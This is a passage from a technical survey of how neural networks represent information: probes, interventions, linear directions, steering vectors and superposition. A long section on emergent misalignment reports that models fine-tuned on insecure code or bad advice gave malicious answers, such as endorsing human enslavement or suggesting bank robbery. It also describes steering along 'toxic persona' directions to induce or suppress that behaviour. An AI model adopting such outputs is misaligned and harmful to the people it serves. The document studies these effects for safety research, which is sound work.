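Performance was measured by macro-F1, an accuracy score averaged over the eight options, on which guessing gets about 0.125. The probes scored 0.683 to 0.725 and the models themselves 0.028 to 0.344. The gap between probe and model ranged from 0.381 to 0.686, and was largest for Mistral 7B, which gave the same answer for 99.8% of the pairs. Part of the gap came from a fixed preference for certain labels, but correcting for that preference still left a gap of at least 0.345.

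The task format may explain part of the remaining gap, since all of these answers came from one prompt template. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised one model's score only from 0.089 to 0.138, while fine-tuning on 400 examples raised three models from between 0.089 and 0.141 to between 0.637 and 0.699. As Liang and colleagues acknowledge, fine-tuning can change the hidden states as well as the way the model reads them, so this gain doesn't show that the hidden states already encoded the answers and the models only had to learn to express them.

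A probe's score also depends on how easily the answer can be predicted from the input. On networks with the same architecture but random weights, the probes scored 0.475 to 0.546, so training added only about 0.2. A standard classifier given only the shapes' measurements reached 0.697. The effect was stronger when the probes predicted whether a whole drawing had too few, enough or too many constraints, with scores of 0.676 to 0.690 on random networks and 0.718 to 0.739 on trained ones. Without the random networks for comparison, the scores on the trained models would have looked like evidence that the models had learned to judge whole drawings.

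Liang and colleagues also trained the same probes on shuffled labels to check whether the probes could fit any labels by memorising them. The probes did far worse on these, by 0.558 to 0.597, which rules out memorisation but does not show whether the model uses what the probes find.

### Intervening on hidden states

To test whether a model uses the geometry of its hidden states, researchers change those states during a run. In activation patching, they copy a hidden state from one run into another. In steering, they usually add the difference between two average hidden states, as Haim and McNamee did with months.

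Liang and colleagues tried both on three of the models. They added strong noise to the tokens of one shape and kept the cases in which this changed the probe's answer. Restoring the original hidden states at layer 4 also restored the answer in 75% to 84% of these cases. This shows that the probe depends on those hidden states, but they did not measure the model's own answer, so we cannot tell whether the model depends on them too. The noise also changed the probe's answer about an unrelated pair of shapes in about 35% of the cases, so its effects were not limited to the targeted shape.

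In the steering experiment, moving hidden states from "no constraint" towards "parallel" produced the intended answer in at most 7.0% of cases at the highest strength, while random directions produced it in up to 8.2%. The model may still use the relation, because a single vector for all drawings could fail if the model encodes "parallel" differently in different contexts.

An intervention can also change the output for reasons unrelated to normal behaviour. In the toy model, the coordinates of both states of "bank" add up to 2. Suppose this holds for every text. Adding (1, 0) to the state in "savings bank" gives (1.5, 1.5). Each coordinate has a value that occurs in ordinary use, but together they add up to 3, so no text produces this state. Training never shaped how later layers respond to such a point, so the resulting output may reveal little about how the model works on real texts.

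Large steps are more likely to produce hidden states that do not occur naturally, so researchers often scale the step by how much natural hidden states vary along its direction. Scaling would not have helped in the toy model, because the step of 1 is exactly the difference between the first coordinates of two natural states. Replacing a hidden state with one from a real text avoids the problem at that position, but the new state may not fit those around it. Some researchers instead steer along curves that follow the natural hidden states.

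Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, list three further faults of current interventions. An intervention on one feature often changes several behaviours at once. It may work on one input and fail on a similar one. And interventions on very different features can change the same behaviour, so there is no principled way to tell which feature normally causes it.

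To show convincingly that a model uses a direction in its representation space, an experiment would therefore need to change the model's own output in the way predicted beforehand, change it more than random vectors of the same length do, and have little effect on unrelated outputs. The steering experiments by Haim and McNamee meet part of this standard, since they shifted the model's answers towards ones chosen in advance.

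### Cases that played no part in the discovery

With thousands of axes, it is easy to find a pattern that fits the examples at hand. If 4,097 or fewer points in a space with 4,096 axes are in general position, as random points almost certainly are, a linear classifier can perfectly separate any labelling of them, even one assigned by coin toss. A perfect fit is therefore evidence only if the classifier also works on examples that were not used to fit it.

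New examples from the same source may not be enough to identify what a neuron represents. Lee and colleagues describe a neuron that is active for every doctor in a translation dataset in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron could represent the profession or the gender, and no further sentence of the same kind would show which. The two readings predict different things for a female doctor or a male nurse. In a real case they cite, a feature linked to refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

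A researcher can also derive predictions from a theory before looking at the data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) does this for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. If models build their representations from a fixed stock of basic features, dictionaries of different sizes, trained on different data, should have many entries in common, contrary to conventional wisdom. The test used newly trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries for two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. These predictions concern what other dictionaries contain, but an explanation of behaviour also has to predict outputs, such as which prompts a model will get wrong.

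Carrying a finding over to other models raises the problem of coordinates again. Two models may have hidden states of different widths, so researchers usually compare them with a similarity measure. Some measures ignore every invertible linear change to the hidden states. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier result that such a measure gives every pair of models the same score when the hidden states are linearly independent and have at least as many dimensions as there are sampled inputs, which makes agreement between models trivial.

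### By-products of training

A geometric property and a behaviour can be correlated because something else causes both. Word frequency, for example, may explain some of the accuracy of Ma and Wolfinger's score for general and specific words. Weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks a network's weights, makes small transformers generalise sooner on arithmetic problems and may well change the shape of their hidden states. If models with tidier hidden states generalise better, weight decay could be causing both the tidiness and the better generalisation.

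The cleanest way to test whether geometry explains behaviour is to change only the geometry while holding the data and settings fixed. In an extreme case, two networks could give the same output for every input but have very different internal organisation. Neither network's organisation could then explain those outputs, because the other network produces them without it. It could at most explain what happens when something changes, for example when training continues.

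### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pair. One network comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking their favourites from a set of variants. Each picture is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The picture therefore shows everything the network does, and each neuron's activity can be drawn as a picture in the same way.

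One of the bred pictures is a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote its network in standard layers without altering the computation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes and mouth. The trained network has a patchwork of irregular patterns in all 12 inner layers and becomes symmetric only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas every such change in the trained network distorts the picture.

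From this, Kumar and colleagues propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which is that conventional training towards a single objective tends to split one concept into disconnected pieces (fracture) and mix things that should be independent (entanglement). The ideal opposite is a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent properties separate. They do not claim that gradient descent always causes fracture.

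Kumar and colleagues consider an objection to the first test, that the trained network might be just as orderly in other coordinates. They used PCA to look for better axes and also changed the weights in random directions, which does not depend on any choice of axes. The trained skull remained disorderly, and the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. These results make the objection unlikely, although PCA tries only one alternative set of axes. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the difference as visible only under intervention, because the two kinds of representation can match on every observed output.

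Evidence from language models is weaker. When Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it was right in all three attempts, but with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese it was wrong in all three. They take this as a sign that GPT-3 has separate mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. The mechanisms may have merged, or they may have stayed separate while training covered more cases. If separate mechanisms are compatible with both right and wrong answers, outputs alone cannot refute the hypothesis.

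Continued training provides a more direct test. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built a network by hand that computes y = |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and trained others from scratch to compute the same function. They then trained all the networks further on positive x only, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, and measured the error on negative x. The hand-built network kept its performance much better than the others, but only when the slope changed in five or more small steps each way. When the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which does not fit the hand-built network's symmetry, that network forgot more than the others.

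The Picbreeder networks gave similar results. Lehman and Stanley trained both kinds of network on part of a picture, for instance to open the skull's mouth, and then measured the damage to the rest. The bred networks forgot less than the trained ones on four such tasks, but all of them forgot a lot when the task was to paint an X on one side of the skull. The bred networks' small size alone does not explain their advantage, since trained networks with the same layout forgot even more than larger trained networks. In another experiment, new networks learned to reproduce both a bred network's picture and the distances among its internal states. They forgot less than ordinary trained networks but more than the bred ones, which links the difference to geometry and not just to whether a network was bred or trained.

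Two networks with the same outputs can learn differently. In the toy model, changing coordinates by A leaves the outputs unchanged but alters the next step of plain gradient descent on the unembedding vectors. Compared with a step taken without the change, and measured in the original coordinates, the new step is four times as long along the first axis and a quarter as long along the second.

Two groups have since asked whether gradient descent inevitably produces fracture. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the wiring of a bred network, randomised most of its weights and retrained it, and some symmetric inner patterns appeared. They also developed a method that removes neurons whose activity closely resembles that of others. To score a network, they changed each weight in turn and asked an image-reading model whether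 the picture was still recognisable. Three standard ways of removing weights scored 0 on all three test pictures, while their method scored 0.05 to 0.07 in its weakest version and higher with better optimisers. The depth at which scores peaked differed between pictures.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports a rerun of Picbreeder with AI models in place of the human visitors. The rerun's skull network was less fractured than one trained by gradient descent, but its weights did not control separate features such as the mouth or eyes. How a network arrives at a picture seems to matter, and human taste may have contributed something that the AI models did not.

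Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the geometry during training. They trained a small second network to compress the main network's internal activity, and penalised the main network wherever the compression failed. On the Picbreeder butterfly, this gave more symmetric inner patterns, though not with every random seed. They also trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, using half of the 9,312 possible problems. Such models often learn to solve the training problems long before the held-out ones, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay alone, the median run needed 98,000 steps to solve 99% of the held-out problems, compared with 8,000 with the best version of the penalty.

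Data and weight decay were the same in both conditions, so neither can account for the difference. The cause of the faster learning is less clear. In two of the four variants, a second network with fixed random weights also cut the median, to 41,000 and 33,000 steps, although it had learned nothing about the main network's regularities. The two-number bottleneck may therefore provide part of the benefit. In another variant, however, the fixed network stopped seven of eight runs from generalising within 150,000 steps.

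Whether large language models have fractured representations is still an open question. Sheppard and colleagues cite orderly curves for counting and days of the week as evidence against fracture. As evidence for it, they cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after prompt changes that preserved meaning. They suggest that representations may be orderly where training data is plentiful and fractured where it is scarce. If so, geometry would be least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where generalisation matters most. Testing this would require a measure of fracture that works inside a language model, and they say better measures are still needed.

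## Concepts as directions

A simple way for a model to store each regularity once is to give it one direction in representation space, for example one for sentiment and another for grammatical number, each with the same meaning in every context. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks work like this. The phrase spread after Nelson Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a probe or a steering vector.

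### All features or some

In 2024 Lewis Smith pointed out that the claim can be read strongly, to mean that all the features a network uses are directions, or weakly, to mean that some are.

The strong reading, that all concepts are directions, is easy to test and almost certainly false. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction gives the day. The weak reading, that some concepts are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because one good example makes it true and its defenders can exclude any counterexample from the "some". Evidence for one feature also doesn't carry over to another, even when the two share a name. For example, some researchers study gender through word pairs such as "king" and "queen", while others study how a model continues "I asked the nurse a question".

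Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore want every claim to name one feature, one model, one layer, one set of inputs and a tolerance for error, so that it can be shown to be false. They also want researchers to say whether they mean that a linear function can recover the feature from the hidden states or that the model uses the feature. The second of the four tests is based on this distinction.

Kiho Park and colleagues had split the hypothesis differently in 2024. For concepts that come in pairs, such as male and female, they stated three claims:

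- Subspace: the differences "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and so on all lie along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept.
- Intervention: adding a vector to the hidden state changes the concept in the output and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

### One vector for three jobs

At the last layer, the output rule ties the first two claims together. Take four tokens with the unembedding vectors (0, 0) for "king", (2, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for the French "roi" and (3, 1) for "reine". Both female-minus-male differences are (2, 0), and both French-minus-English differences are (1, 1), so the subspace claim holds for gender and for language. For any last hidden state h,

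log [p(queen | h) / p(king | h)] = h·u_queen − h·u_king = h·(2, 0)

The difference between the unembedding vectors of the female and male words is therefore also a probe. Its dot product with h gives the log-odds of the female word over the male one, in French as well as English.

However, adding the probe vector (2, 0) to h changes language as well as gender. It raises the log-odds of the female word by 4 and those of the French word by (2, 0)·(1, 1) = 2. A vector that changes only gender has to be perpendicular to (1, 1). One such vector is (1, −1), which points 45 degrees away from the probe.

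Yao and colleagues prove that only one rule for turning probes into steering vectors gives consistent results under every invertible change of coordinates, and that rule sends every probe to zero. Linking probes to steering vectors requires an inner product, a convention for measuring lengths and angles.

Park and colleagues choose the convention to suit the concepts. They call two concepts causally separable if either can vary without the other, as gender and language can. Under their causal inner product, the vectors of causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Using this inner product is equivalent to multiplying the unembedding vectors by a matrix A and the hidden states by its inverse transpose. Xiong notes that this change of coordinates leaves every probability the same. In the example, an A that maps (x, y) to (x − y, y) keeps the gender difference at (2, 0) and turns the language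 difference into (0, 1). The steering vector (1, −1) becomes (1, 0), so it now points the same way as the probe and the gender difference.

Nobody has a list of every separable pair of concepts for a real vocabulary, so Park and colleagues estimated A by whitening, which rescales the unembedding vectors until they vary equally in all directions. They then found that directions for separable concepts, such as gender and translation into French, were roughly perpendicular in Llama 2 7B. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and later work that Lee, Canby and colleagues cite found that whitening can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular.

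The output rule also gives a reason why training should produce such directions. Training pushes the model's log-odds towards those in the data. Suppose that in every context the odds of "queen" over "king" equal the odds of "reine" over "roi". A model that matches the data then satisfies

h·(u_queen − u_king) = h·(u_reine − u_roi)

for every h. If the hidden states span the whole space, the two differences must be the same vector. Real odds are never exactly equal, so real differences are only roughly parallel. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) develops a fuller argument, with unobserved yes-or-no concepts behind both the context and the next token. There, linear structure comes from the softmax objective together with the tendency of gradient descent to settle on particular solutions among the many that fit.

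The causal inner product and the training argument both start from the formula for p(y | h), which holds only at the final layer, where the hidden state is multiplied by the unembedding vectors. Neither proof covers a steering vector added at layer 13 of 32. Yet experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers. One study of six traits, including refusal and flattery, found that probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Lee, Canby and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Directions may be clearest in the middle layers because those layers also help predict tokens beyond the next one.

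### Word analogies and a board game

The idea that relations are directions began with word vectors. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", one computes "king" − "man" + "woman" and picks the word whose vector is most similar to the result by cosine. GloVe word vectors, from 2014, scored 75% on a standard set of such questions but under 30% on BATS, a larger set from 2016. The older set concentrates on a few relations, such as countries and their capitals, whereas BATS spreads its questions over 40 relations.

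Language models also represent only some relations linearly. In GPT-J, a linear function of the subject's hidden state approximates the object's representation well for countries and capitals, but not for companies and their chief executives, although the model has learned both relations well. Later work connects this difference to how often the two names occur together in the training data. A model can evidently learn a relation without representing it linearly, so linearity cannot be a general explanation of what models learn.

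A failed probe can also mean that the researcher looked for the wrong feature. OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on move records of the board game Othello, learns to predict legal moves without being given the board. Linear probes trained to predict from its hidden states whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62% to 75% accurate. When Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead labelled the pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, the probes reached 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers.

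The "black/white" and "mine/yours" labellings contain the same information once you know whose turn it is. But because the players alternate, a direction that represents "mine" stands for black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its weights every turn. The rules for legal moves are the same for both colours, so "mine" and "yours" are also the labels the network needs to apply them.

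Relabelling until a probe succeeds would make the hypothesis unfalsifiable again. To avoid this, Nanda and colleagues also added vectors along the "mine" and "yours" directions. This changed which moves the network predicted, so the network does use those directions.

### How one direction could spread a change

If many contexts share a direction, training that shifts it in one context should change behaviour in others. The arithmetic of a single training step shows how. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller data set. Take a matrix W inside some layer that multiplies a vector h. One gradient step on one example changes W by −η g hᵀ, where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output Wh. For any other text, with the vector h′ at the same place, the output changes by

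ΔW h′ = −η (h·h′) g

The change lies along g for every text. If later layers treat that direction as something like "give harmful advice", training on harmful medical advice will also affect answers about tax. The size of the change depends on h·h′, so it should be larger for texts whose vectors resemble those of the training data. Real fine-tuning changes many matrices over many steps, and later layers can respond differently to the same change. Still, the account predicts that models fine-tuned on different bad data will move in similar directions, and that the effect will fade as texts become less like the training data.

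### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and even spoke in favour of enslaving humans. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, obtained the same effect by fine-tuning on wrong answers in eight other fields, from health to car maintenance. When asked how to make money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Fine-tuning on correct answers in the same fields did not have this effect.

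In 2025, three groups explained the spread of misalignment with directions, which they found in different ways. Anna Soligo and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, subtracted a fine-tuned model's average hidden state on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding this vector to a normal model's hidden states made the model misaligned, and removing it from several other misaligned models made them less misaligned. Vectors from models trained on different data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

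Runjin Chen and colleagues built persona vectors from prompts alone, before any fine-tuning. They told a model to be evil, then to be kind, and took the difference between its average hidden states under the two instructions. Narrow fine-tuning moved models along such vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a plain-language description of a trait is enough to extract its vector automatically, and the vector can be used to monitor and suppress the trait.

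Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched for directions without naming a trait first. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o, which gave 2.1 million directions. They measured how much more active each direction became on 44 test questions after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept the 1,000 with the largest increases. They then steered the original model with each one, and for the most promising they adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. The ten directions that stood out made GPT-4o misaligned when added, and made the fine-tuned models less misaligned when subtracted.

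The strongest of the ten directions, which Wang and colleagues called the toxic persona, is most active on texts that quote morally questionable characters. The increase in its activity separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. It rose even when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a bad character because that character makes those answers more likely. On this account, the model also picks up the character's other habits. Some reasoning models that they rewarded for bad answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

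This is good evidence that the model uses the directions, but not that there is a single "evil" direction. Steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm direction did produce errors. Each fine-tuned model also had its own mix of active directions and types of misbehaviour.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. From the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, they selected about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. A fifth of these induced misalignment when used for steering. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning itself reached at most 35%. In three of the models, they also steered with directions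 chosen at random from those that had changed most. At their most effective strength, these made 0.06% to 0.20% of answers misaligned on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected directions.

How much a direction's activity changed did not predict how well it steered, so the change is a poor guide to which directions matter. A direction that can cause misalignment is also not necessarily the one that caused it in a fine-tuned model. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, subtracting the directions that best induced misalignment did not consistently re-align the fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakens some directions. Restoring them re-aligned the models, though subtracting many of them from the original model did little harm.

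### Whether the direction is shared

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of the model that write the misalignment direction. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each model they ranked 368 attention heads (the parallel averages within a layer) by how far each head, copied into the original model, moved its hidden state towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the output of the top five with that of the original model cut misaligned answers:

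| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads from the same layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The final test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers each, but for every model the reduction was larger than with any of the ten random sets. However, all three data sets consist of bad advice in the same question-and-answer format, and this shared format may be why the models share heads.

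*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility in Olmo 3.1 32B. The misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, in line with Soligo and colleagues' work, while those from medical advice and insecure code had an average cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. Removing an unrelated direction should have little effect, so the insecure-code direction may carry something that suppresses misaligned answers in the medical model. A comparison with random directions would help settle this.

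Format accounts for part of the difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as code instead of advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the directions from bad medical advice and from the same advice rewritten as code had a cosine similarity of only 0.46. All these directions come from fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so a change of coordinates probably doesn't explain the low cosines.

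Similar behaviour does not require similar directions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured changes in eight kinds of misbehaviour after fine-tuning on 13 data sets, including insecure code. One component captured 77.5% of the variation, so the eight kinds largely rose and fell together, but hidden states could produce that pattern in several ways.

The evidence better supports the second prediction, that the effect fades with distance. Li and colleagues took 822 user prompts and measured, in the base model, the cosine distance between each prompt's hidden state and the average hidden state of the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, a judge model scored the answers for evil intent. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get answers with more evil intent. In the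 base models, the correlation was only −0.07.

The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged scores in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer. Open-ended prompts also lay closer to the advice data and give a model more opportunity to misbehave. This could explain part of the correlation for the three advice data sets, but not for insecure code, where distance and open-endedness were not strongly related.

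*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a more modest result for individual questions, where hidden states from before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. Geometry measured in advance predicts new cases here, but imperfectly.

The distance results are also evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches the model to an evil character. Li and colleagues used a system prompt to tell four base models to be evil. These models' answers were worse on average than those of the fine-tuned models, but the correlation between distance and how bad the answers were averaged only −0.08, and its sign varied between models.

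### Rival explanations

Fine-tuning might also cause misalignment by removing good behaviour instead of adding bad behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that safety training creates directions that many domains share, so suppressing them in one domain weakens safe behaviour in all of them. This explanation also relies on shared directions, but it predicts that fine-tuning will misalign a model less if the model has had no safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned it about as much as the ordinary version. When they used reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini, the version without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary one. The loss of safety training therefore cannot be the whole cause, although the weakened directions that OpenAI found suggest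 that some loss does occur.

Zhang and colleagues consider another kind of forgetting, in which the model partly reverts to its state before post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant). Across questions, misaligned models' scores correlated only weakly with the pre-trained model's, at about 0.3 on average, and the score distributions usually differed. The pre-trained model seems to influence which questions get misaligned answers, but the fine-tuning data matters too.

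*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on the phenomenon itself. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but the effect depended on surface traits such as response length. When these were controlled for, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery, and their hidden states drifted back and forth whether behaviour was getting better or worse. Wang and colleagues had also found a fast recovery, with only 0.1% of answers still misaligned after 35 steps on four secure-code examples each. Given the later results, it is unclear how much of that recovery came from the style of the examples.

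The source of the fine-tuning data also matters. Vetter and colleagues retrieved the web documents that most strongly activated the misalignment directions, many of them about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably misalign models, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment after fine-tuning on answers that people had written to chemistry questions on an online forum, and the most down-voted answers caused more of it than the most up-voted. Both results fit the view that the question-and-answer form is important. If activating a "villain" direction were enough, fine-tuning on stories about villains should also have misaligned the models.

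### Steering vectors that reverse

Steering vectors rely on one direction working for every input, which is often not the case. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied the standard recipe on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each of 250 questions, the recipe takes the hidden state at layer 13 with the answer that matches the behaviour filled in, and subtracts the hidden state with the other answer filled in. The average of these differences is the steering vector. Braun then added this vector to the hidden state on 500 new questions and measured how this changed the logit difference between the matching answer and the other one.

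Daniel Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that steering vectors move many inputs in the wrong direction even when the average effect is as intended. Part of the cause was the model's preference for certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen 14B too, so the difficulty seems to depend largely on the behaviour or the questions. The vectors also worked less well when the instructions around the question changed.

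Averaging alone can produce reversals. Suppose that for three questions the steps from the non-matching to the matching answer are (2, 0), (2, 0) and (−1, 0). The steering vector is their average, (1, 0), which pushes the first two questions towards the matching answer and the third away from it.

Steering was more reliable for behaviours with high values on two measurements made before any steering. The first is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. In the example it is 1/3, because two differences point the same way as the vector and one points the opposite way. The second is the distance between the averages of the two groups of hidden states along the steering direction, relative to the spread within each group. Braun concludes that steering fails where a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

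Braun also built vectors from seven styles of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well overall. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each behaviour has one direction. Several directions may each capture part of a larger structure, or many vectors may have a component along the one direction that matters.

Braun's measurements rank behaviours but do not show which individual question will reverse. Li and colleagues came closer to predicting the effect of a small change to one prompt. Appending a few random tokens to eight questions left their meaning intact but changed a fine-tuned model's average score for evil intent by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Neither distance from the training data nor the misalignment direction predicted these changes consistently. A direction fitted to the scores on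 the 822 user prompts did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 for appended tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. The fit requires scores from the model after fine-tuning, so it cannot be used to predict problems before training begins.

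## More concepts than dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If every concept needed its own such direction, a language model would soon run out, because it has to represent words, people, places, grammar and tone. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap. The overlap causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up part of the others. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small network, or toy model, in 2022. Researchers have since used the idea to explain why larger language models perform better and why tiny changes to an input can cause a network to make errors.

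### A narrow layer and a ReLU

The toy model has n features, such as "the text is in French" or "the text mentions a dog". The features are sparse, meaning that each has the value zero on most inputs. A matrix W compresses the list of values f into a hidden vector h with only m numbers, where m is smaller than n:

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

The column wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i. To read the features back, the network takes the dot product of h with each direction, adds a constant bᵢ and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

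estimate of fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Training adjusts W and b to make the squared error of these estimates small. Writing out the dot product separates the feature from the interference:

wᵢ·h = fᵢ‖wᵢ‖² + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over all other features j

The sum is zero if the directions are perpendicular, or if all the other features happen to be zero.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. The features, f₁ and f₂, are each independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Their directions are +1 and −1, so the representation is h = f₁ − f₂. The readout is ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

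| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | ReLU readout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) |

A linear readout does much worse. It can explain at most a share of f₁'s variance equal to the squared correlation between f₁ and h. If each feature has variance v, the covariance of f₁ with h is v and the variance of h is 2v, so the squared correlation is v²/(v × 2v) = 1/2. Even the best linear readout therefore leaves half the variance unexplained, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout fails only when both features are present, which leaves a share p²/(p(1 − p)) = p/(1 − p) unexplained. That is 11% when each feature occurs in one input out of ten, and 1% when it occurs in one out of a hundred. So a linear probe can score badly on a feature that a later layer with a ReLU could read almost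 perfectly.

The network could instead give its one dimension to the first feature and always guess zero for the second. The total squared error would then be p, compared with 2p² for superposition, so superposition is better when p is below 1/2. Guessing the second feature's average instead of zero reduces the error a little, which lowers the break-even point to 1/3.

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −1/2. When one feature has the value 1 and the others are 0, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU removes the negative ones. When all three features have the value 1, their directions cancel and h is zero, so no readout can distinguish this input from one with no features present. Superposition therefore works only if such combinations are rare.

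Elhage and colleagues found triangles like this in trained networks, as well as opposite pairs, pentagons and tetrahedra. Depending on how sparse and important the features were, training gave some their own dimension, made others share dimensions, and dropped the rest. Positive overlaps are harder to remove than negative ones. A negative constant bᵢ can push small positive readings below zero, but it also shrinks the readings of features that are present.

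### Neurons that respond to several things

A neuron may respond to both French and dogs because of the choice of axes, even without superposition. Suppose two features lie along the two axes of a plane, so that each coordinate, or neuron, responds to one of them. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so a linear readout recovers each feature exactly.

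Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by directions rather than neurons. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single readout recovers each feature to a stated accuracy. Neurons that respond to several features also appear in networks with more dimensions than they need. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron, and that some training settings then keep them there.

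Other changes of coordinates do alter angles, but they cannot always remove overlap. If the feature directions are linearly independent, some invertible change of coordinates makes them all perpendicular. If there are more features than dimensions, no change of coordinates can do this, so some overlap is a property of the model and not of the coordinates chosen.

### The least possible overlap

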